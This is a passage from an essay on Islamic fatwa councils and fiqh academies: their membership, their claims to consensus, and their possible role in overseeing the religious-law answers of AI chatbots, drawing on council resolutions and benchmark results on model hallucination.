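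Mustafa al-Zarqa wanted academies to live on endowments and alms instead of government money. Other reformers propose a central world academy, with members elected by scholars at an international conference. Sabry doubts it could be independent, since the host country could cancel its meetings and other countries could stop their scholars from attending. He prefers to reform the existing academies and let each decide by majority vote whether to dismiss a member. Elections among scholars would reduce governments' influence, but the winners would represent scholars, not the Muslims who live under their rulings. Iqbal's parliament would have represented those Muslims better, but its members would have known little law.

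Women are the largest group missing from the fiqh academies. Sabry, writing in 2024, says the academies still have no female members, calls them "patriarchal institutions" and finds no good argument for the exclusion. Amra bint Abd al-Rahman (d. about 717), a student of the Prophet's widow Aisha, issued legal opinions in Medina, and Hujayma al-Awsabiyya (d. 700) taught law to men in Damascus. Biographical dictionaries list many later women jurists. If women can be mujtahids, the exclusion weakens the claim that a council's majority is ijma', because an all-male body leaves out scholars whose agreement the classical definition requires. The exclusion matters most in family law, where women are subject to rulings they had no part in making.

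The academies have not consulted many other professions either. Sabry found that the Jeddah Academy's outside experts came only from economics and medicine, although jurists also need sociologists for questions about suicide, bullying or sexual harassment.

### Whose authority do councils protect?

In the twentieth century many Muslims stopped accepting that religious scholars alone could speak for Islam. The Berkley Center's *Who Speaks for Islam?* (2026) links the change to mass education, digital technology and migration. Reformers with a modern education also attacked ijma' (consensus). The Pakistani scholar Fazlur Rahman called it a mechanism of "traditional authoritarianism" and blamed it for the stagnation of Sunni thought. Zaman, in *Rethinking Consensus* (2012), adds that Islamists who say Muslims went wrong over the centuries in effect deny that the community is safe from error.

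Zaman's 2006 chapter describes how many scholars responded by redefining consensus as a collective effort that could include other people. He asks whether they value different voices for their own sake or are making "a plea for their own voices to be heard" as their influence shrinks. He notes that even when scholars say they only want to keep the Islamic tradition relevant, their argument puts them back at the centre, because they believe they know the tradition best. Zaman thinks their real intentions are hard to establish, and finds it more useful to study how much their proposals differ.

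The academies' procedures partly support his suspicion. According to Sabry, scientists usually join the jurists in discussing the facts, but only jurists are present when members debate the final text and vote. An academy can therefore use a physician's knowledge without sharing its authority with him.

Advocates answer that religious scholars are specialists, and that nobody asks a bridge engineer to let the public take part in his decisions. They can cite al-Ghazali, who held that a grammarian's dissent counts on a point of grammar but does not affect a consensus on law. Zaman replies that treating religion as a specialised field like any other is a modern idea. A better defence may be that the scholars' interest in keeping their authority does not make their rulings wrong. Physicians also profit from licensing rules, but those rules still protect patients from quacks. The comparison is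 incomplete because patients can see whether a treatment works, and most rulings cannot be tested that way.

Yusuf al-Qaradawi read the hadith about error as protecting only the community as a whole from mistakes, not any scholar or group of scholars. He confined ijma' to the "constants of the community", the beliefs and basic laws that every generation has accepted, and left other questions open to ijtihad. On this view, no council can create an ijma' by voting.

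Zaman doubts that al-Qaradawi left as much open as he suggested. Al-Qaradawi expected sincere believers to agree on everything important, and Zaman warns that this expectation could easily lead to treating people who disagree as bad Muslims. He also observes that scholars have found it easier to question consensus (ijma') in theory than to question particular rulings that rest on it. In 1925 the Azhar scholar Ali Abd al-Raziq argued that Islam did not require a caliphate, an office that jurists had justified mainly by ijma', and Al-Azhar's leading scholars condemned and ostracised him.

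Al-Qaradawi faced this resistance too, when he and some colleagues on the European Council defended a convert's right to stay married to her non-Muslim husband. Ebrahim Moosa (2015), reviewing Zaman's later book, *Modern Islamic Thought in a Radical Age*, reports that many scholars accused al-Qaradawi of undermining the "constants of the community".

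## Councils as a model for governing AI moral guidance

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that millions of Muslims now put religious questions to AI models such as GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The kidney patient who wonders whether to accept her brother's organ can get an answer in seconds, but she may not learn which jurists it comes from, or whether it comes from any. Fatwa councils have started to respond, and their methods may also help anyone who supervises what AI systems tell people about right and wrong.

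### What councils have decided about AI

The Jeddah Academy took up AI at its Doha session in May 2025. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the council held that people may develop and use AI by default, on six conditions:

1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes are lawful.
2. The technology brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
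4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It does not threaten individuals, society or national security.
6. Its use is honest, properly documented and transparent.

Members also recommended a study of whether the law could grant AI legal personality, which would let a system own property or make contracts in its own right. Companies already have that status, but Malaysia's Federal Court held in 2025 that a company cannot believe, pray or fast. By the same reasoning, legal personality would not by itself make an AI system eligible to be a mufti.

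Before ruling, the council reviewed its earlier resolutions on moral rights, smart contracts and prayer behind an imam on the telephone, radio or television. It also reviewed the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World, which ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, issued in 2025. The Charter does not appear in any of the six conditions, so the council seems to have taken note of it without adopting it.

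Resolution 258 contains nothing about who may issue fatwas, so citing it as a ban on AI muftis is a mistake. A jurist could try to derive limits from its conditions, for instance by arguing that transparency obliges a chatbot to show its sources, but the council did not do so. It also gave no evidence or argument for the conditions, so a developer cannot tell whether the third condition forbids a model from summarising a historian's criticism of a religion or only from mocking the religion.

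Turkey's state religious authority, the Presidency of Religious Affairs (Diyanet), brought fatwa boards together in Istanbul on 23–24 November 2026. The hundred delegates, from 52 countries, included ministers of religious affairs, national muftis and heads of fatwa councils, according to Malatya Haber's *Uluslararası Fetva Kurulları İstişare Toplantısı* (2026). In a speech reported in Sabah's *Dijital kontrolsüzlük dini bilgiyi kirletiyor* (2026), Diyanet's president, Safi Arpaguş, complained that uncontrolled digital media were polluting religious knowledge. He said people could find information easily but had great trouble telling true from false, which caused "fatwa confusion". He wanted the public to see fatwa boards as places they could trust, and said reliable digital platforms were urgently needed.

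The delegates' final declaration comes much closer to a rule on AI fatwas. In the clause quoted in Yeni Asya's *Haktan yana durun* (2026), they accepted AI applications as research tools but held that nobody should regard them as a fatwa authority. They considered it wrong to take fatwas from such applications, which lack the methodology of ijtihad and fatwa, knowledge of context, and human responsibility. They also told fatwa institutions to become more visible online and make their fatwas easier to reach.

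Some of the delegates' reasons may weaken as models improve. Researchers can test whether a model knows the methods of ijtihad, and later models may do better. Knowledge of context is also a matter of degree, since a chatbot can ask a family about its rent and income, while a mufti on live television often learns very little about the caller. The argument from responsibility does not depend on ability. Ibn Nujaym required a mufti to be reliable in his religion and private conduct, and the hadith about the judge's reward assumes someone who can earn one. A model has no such moral or religious standing, however accurate it is, though the people who choose its sources do.

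Egyptian officials have focused on muftis rather than AI systems. *Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*, from Dar Al-Ifta, reports on a meeting about training competent muftis in the age of AI, with delegations from more than 80 countries. The meeting's closing statement called for muftis with both deep scholarship and advanced technological skills.

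### What models do without a council

Elmahjub and colleagues tested how well nine AI models handle Islamic law from their training alone. They built 718 test items, covering 13 kinds of task, from 38 legal texts written over 1,200 years and drawn from four Sunni and three Shia schools. The easiest tasks require recalling facts about books and authors. Medium-difficulty tasks include listing the conditions of a contract. The hardest require finding the rationale of a rule, extending the rule to a new case by analogy, or comparing schools. Human experts and another AI model assessed the answers.

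| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Best model, correct answers | 67.65% |
| Best model, hallucinated answers | 21.25% |
| Weakest models | Under 35% correct, over 55% hallucinated |
| Hallucination on tasks of middling difficulty | Up to 73% |
| Models that accepted false premises more than 40% of the time | 6 of 9 |
| Highest rate of accepting false premises | 86.27% |

Hallucination here covers invented rulings, opinions credited to the wrong jurist and incorrect citations. The models did better on the hardest tasks than on those of medium difficulty. Elmahjub and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of knowledge the tasks require. A model can answer a harder question about a rule's purpose in general terms, but it has to know the exact text to list a contract's conditions. Its long, fluent answer about the purpose may therefore lead a reader to trust its list of conditions too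 much.

This weakness would matter for the councils' rulings, many of which are conditional permissions. Suppose a man who already owns a suitable house asks whether the European Council lets him take a mortgage on another. A model that reproduces the permission but omits the condition about a second house will give him the opposite of the Council's answer.

A false premise is a mistake built into the question, as when someone asks why the Jeddah Academy approved organised tawarruq, which it banned in 2009. A model that accepts the premise will justify a ruling that does not exist. The models that did this most often also tended to score lowest overall (correlation −0.87 across nine models). Adding worked examples to the prompt improved only two models by more than one percent, and it raised the rate at which models accepted false premises by 3.49 percentage points.

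The percentages will soon be out of date, since the paper appeared in February 2026 and developers have released stronger models since. The paper also tested knowledge of older legal texts, not council resolutions, and did not give the models the search tools that many chatbots now use. The pattern of errors is more useful than the scores, because a council can use it to decide which answers to check first.

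An earlier benchmark, FiqhQA, shows that developers can reduce wrong answers by having a chatbot decline more questions. On 960 questions about worship, GPT-4o answered 46 percent correctly in English and 28 percent in Arabic. It did better on Hanafi law (56 percent) than on Maliki law (37 percent), which Elmahjub and colleagues think reflects the websites in its training data. Google's Gemini declined to answer 90 percent of the time and was wrong only 1 percent of the time. A chatbot that refuses so often is of little use on its own, but it could be acceptable if a human scholar answered the questions it refused.

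Elmahjub and colleagues want developers to improve models' accuracy by training them on large collections of hadith, legal works from the main schools and codified law. That should reduce invented citations, but it would not resolve the Istanbul delegates' objection about responsibility, because there would still be no one accountable for a particular ruling.

### Vetted chatbots and referral

Another approach is to let the software search only fatwas that a council has approved. The software uses semantic search, which matches texts by meaning, so a question about a "home loan" can bring up a ruling on "mortgages". If it finds a close match, it shows the fatwa or a summary; otherwise, it should pass the question to a mufti.

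Some religious authorities have introduced such services. Dubai's Islamic affairs department opened a "virtual ifta" service in 2019, beginning with questions about prayer. In 2025, officials at the Grand Mosque in Makkah introduced a robot that answers visitors' questions from a database and can connect them to a mufti by video call for questions the database doesn't cover. Çelik (2025), in *Yapay Zekâ Teknolojilerinin Fetva Hizmetlerine Potansiyel Katkıları*, considers how AI, including semantic search of the Diyanet fatwa database, could help prepare and deliver fatwas. In such an arrangement, the council still writes the answers and the software retrieves them, which the Istanbul declaration allows.

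Search reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Elmahjub and colleagues summarise a test of American legal research tools in which GPT-4, working without documents, was accurate 49 percent of the time and hallucinated 43 percent of the time. Lexis+ AI, which searches a legal database, was accurate 65 percent of the time and hallucinated 17 percent of the time. Westlaw's tool, which also searches, hallucinated less than GPT-4 (33 percent) but was also less accurate (42 percent). A program that shows the council's own words avoids errors of paraphrase, but it can still show the wrong fatwa. The Norwegian family that wanted to sell its flat and borrow for a larger one would probably get the European Council's mortgage ruling, but would still need someone to say whether it covered their case.

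A small approved collection has another drawback. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that training on fatwas from a single source could produce a "legal monoculture" that loses the variety of Islamic jurisprudence. Someone who reads a council's fatwas in a book knows which council issued them, but when a chatbot gives the same view, it can look like the view of Islam as a whole.

### Five functions of a council

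A council could do more for an AI system than supply it with texts. The table lists five functions that existing bodies already perform, at least in part. The first two are based on published proposals. The other three are inferences from the councils' record and do not appear in Resolution 258 or the Istanbul clause on AI.

| Function | Where councils or boards already do it | Basis for applying it to AI |
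|---|---|---|
| Issue reasoned positions on new questions | Fiqh academies, MUI | Published: the Istanbul declaration keeps fatwas with human institutions, and Resolution 258 calls for symposiums on AI |
| Approve sources | Halal auditors, compilers of official fatwa collections | Published: Arpaguş's call for reliable platforms, Çelik on the Diyanet database |
| Review answers | Sharia boards that check a bank's operations | Inference |
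| Record dissent | Makkah Council, on insurance and surrogacy | Inference |
| Hear challenges | Makkah Council's reversal on surrogacy, after members objected | Inference |

An AI system needs the reasons for a ruling as well as the result, because users will ask about cases the jurists did not foresee. In its mortgage resolution, the European Council argued that renting leaves a family insecure, so a model can infer that the permission is weaker for a couple with a protected lifelong tenancy. The Jeddah Academy's ruling on brain death is harder to apply to new cases, because the council never explained why the brain must have begun to degenerate.

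A council approving sources would have to approve particular texts and translations rather than whole websites. The Jeddah Academy's own news bulletin announced rulings on two subjects that the Academy's council had postponed, and the circulating English version of the mortgage fatwa garbles one of its arguments.

Jurists could review a random sample of a system's answers. If 1 percent of all its answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be about 5 percent (0.99^300). A council that found none could therefore be fairly sure that the error rate was below 1 percent. A random sample would include few questions on subjects such as withdrawing a ventilator, so reviewers should also check answers on the subjects where mistakes do the most harm. Reviewers would need to be independent of the developer, unlike the scholars on sharia boards, whom the banks pay.

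Recording dissent would mean storing the vote and the minority's reasons along with each ruling. The Azhar fatwa of 2002 contains neither. A chatbot that relied only on the fatwa's text could not tell an Egyptian saver that some members had voted against it, or explain why.

People also need a way to challenge an answer. The Selangor committee condemned Sisters in Islam without giving the group a hearing, and an AI company could as easily refuse to hear a jurist whose opinion its model misreports. A system that had stored the Makkah Council's first ruling on surrogacy would also keep repeating it after the Council withdrew it, unless someone corrected the system. Software has an advantage over books and pamphlets here, because one correction can change every later answer.

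### When councils disagree

Approved sources often conflict. A developer could have the system follow one supreme body, let each user choose a body, or present the range of rulings with the reasons for each. The rulings on mortgages and brain death show where each design fails.

| Design | Family in Dublin considering a mortgage | Father diagnosed as brain-dead |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one supreme body (the Jeddah Academy) | Loan at interest forbidden, with no European exception | Dead at diagnosis for all legal purposes |
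| Follow the body the user chooses | Depends on the family's choice | Relatives may choose different bodies and get different dates of death |
| Present the range with reasons | Family weighs the permission, its conditions and the dissent | Relatives understand the dispute, but somebody must still fix one date |

A single supreme body would give consistent rulings, let reviewers check answers against one text, and make it clear to users who is responsible. The Jeddah Academy has already claimed this position in Resolution 262. But the family in Dublin would lose the judgment of the council that knew its housing market best, and a follower of al-Sistani would receive a definition of death that his own authority rejects. Malik refused to let the caliph impose one law book on Muslims whose teachers had learned different practices. A chatbot that followed a single body could impose that uniformity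 on millions of users in many countries, even if no ruler ordered it.

Letting users choose is closer to how lay Muslims have always practised taqlid. Dar al-Ifta tells savers that they may follow any scholar who permits bank returns. But people can choose a body for the answer it will give. Officials in Aceh asked for a local council's fatwa because they disliked MUI's, and someone who wants to buy a house can do the same in a settings menu. Many users would also not know how the European Council differs from the Makkah Council, so most would probably keep the default, and the developer would in effect be choosing for them.

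Letting people choose which council to follow does not work when a ruling affects several people, as when a son dies after his father is diagnosed as brain-dead but before the father's heart stops. If the father leaves 240,000 euros, a wife and two sons, and the elder son dies in that interval, the rulings divide the estate differently. Under the Jeddah ruling, the father's widow receives an eighth, 30,000 euros, and each son receives 105,000, with the elder son's share passing to his own heirs. Under the Makkah ruling, the elder son inherits nothing and his brother receives 210,000. If the elder son's widow consults the Jeddah Academy and the younger son consults the Makkah Council, each will get a correct report of a real ruling, but they will still disagree about who inherits 105,000 euros.

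Presenting the range of views fits the theory of ijtihad best, since a council's ruling is only probable. It also helps the Dublin family, who would learn that the Council's members disagreed about whether renting was adequate and could then look at their own rent and lease.

But readers can misunderstand a range of opinions, as they did when the European Council listed several positions on the wife who converts. A model can also mislead readers by giving a fringe opinion as much space as one that most jurists hold. And it has to state each position accurately, which requires exact knowledge of the position's conditions, and models lacked that knowledge in IslamicLegalBench.

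The best design probably depends on who is affected by the answer. For the mortgage, a system could give the ruling of the user's chosen body first, then explain the main disagreement and the reasons for it, and offer a human scholar. For the date of death, it should explain the dispute and say which standard the hospital and the court apply, because relatives cannot each use a different one. Saudi families, for example, would learn that their hospitals follow the Jeddah ruling.

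### What developers have done with religious bodies

The documented contacts between AI companies and religious bodies mostly concern general principles. Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life in February 2020, and Muslim and Jewish leaders signed in January 2023. Signatories endorse principles such as transparency, inclusion and accountability, but the document gives religious bodies no say over how a model answers a question.

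In July 2026 the Muslim Council of Elders and the ethics foundation Globethics gathered religious leaders and technology pioneers in Geneva to discuss a responsible future for AI, Al Bayan reported. Such meetings may build trust, but they resemble the conferences that preceded the fiqh academies more than the academies themselves, because nobody at them approves sources or corrects answers.

MUI's work on vaccines is a more demanding precedent, because its auditors examined the manufacturer's documents before the Fatwa Commission ruled. A council could ask an AI company for comparable evidence, such as a list of the fatwa collections used to train a model and the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. MUI had leverage because its halal certificate was valuable. No council has similar leverage over the largest AI developers, most of whose customers are not Muslim.

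### Objections and replies

The Istanbul guest list shows the danger of state capture. According to *Syria joins international meeting of Islamic religious authorities in Istanbul* (Ali, 2026), Diyanet is a state body, ministers attended, and Syria's delegation included its deputy minister of religious endowments as well as its grand mufti. Egypt's conference on AI and muftis took place under President Sisi's patronage. A government that controlled a chatbot's approved sources could shape private answers on a scale that licensing muftis does not allow. Egypt's 2025 law penalises unauthorised fatwas and the media outlets that publish them, and a court may someday have to decide whether a foreign chatbot counts as issuing such fatwas or as a media outlet.

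Companies could also capture a council, by paying its members or by choosing the most accommodating one. Using several councils from different countries, with published votes and funding, would make both kinds of capture harder, as would Al-Zarqa's proposal to fund academies from endowments. These measures would not remove the problem. Governments appoint the members of the Jeddah Academy and many of the bodies that met in Istanbul, and councils outside state control, such as the European one, have their own patrons.

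Councils are also slow. The Jeddah Academy ruled on AI two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and its English page for the resolution is dated six months later. But councils ruled long ago on most of the questions that people ask a chatbot. MUI took only fourteen days to answer the health minister's request about the measles-rubella vaccine, with its auditors' report and the doctors' testimony in hand. For a question that no council has considered, a system could say so and refer the user to a scholar rather than invent a fatwa.

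Critics of councils could add that AI would spread false claims of unanimity. A model trained only on al-Bar's claim of a consensus on brain death could not report that other members of the Jeddah Academy rejected it. If many chatbots then repeated the claim, their agreement would add no evidence because, like bloc votes in the jury theorem, their answers would not be independent. Storing dissents would help if councils publish them. A developer who relied on the European Council's official texts would have missed al-Barazi and Hasan's objection to the mortgage ruling.

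The hardest objection is that councils leave people out. Sabry found no women in the fiqh academies, so a wife who asked a vetted chatbot about divorce would receive rulings that only men had voted on. Many councils are entirely Sunni. Reformers such as Sisters in Islam would be unlikely to want the Selangor committee to approve a model's sources. A general-purpose system also answers Christians, Hindus and atheists, over whom no fatwa council claims authority.

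Defenders of the council model can reply that a council's approval would cover only questions about Islamic law from people who want an answer based on it. Other communities could set up their own bodies, and a developer could add women jurists and Shia authorities to its sources without waiting for an academy to admit them. This arrangement works for a user who says which tradition she follows. If she doesn't name one and asks whether it is wrong to accept a kidney from her brother, the developer has to decide whether a jurist, a physician or a moral philosopher should shape the reply, and no fatwa council can make that decision for everyone.
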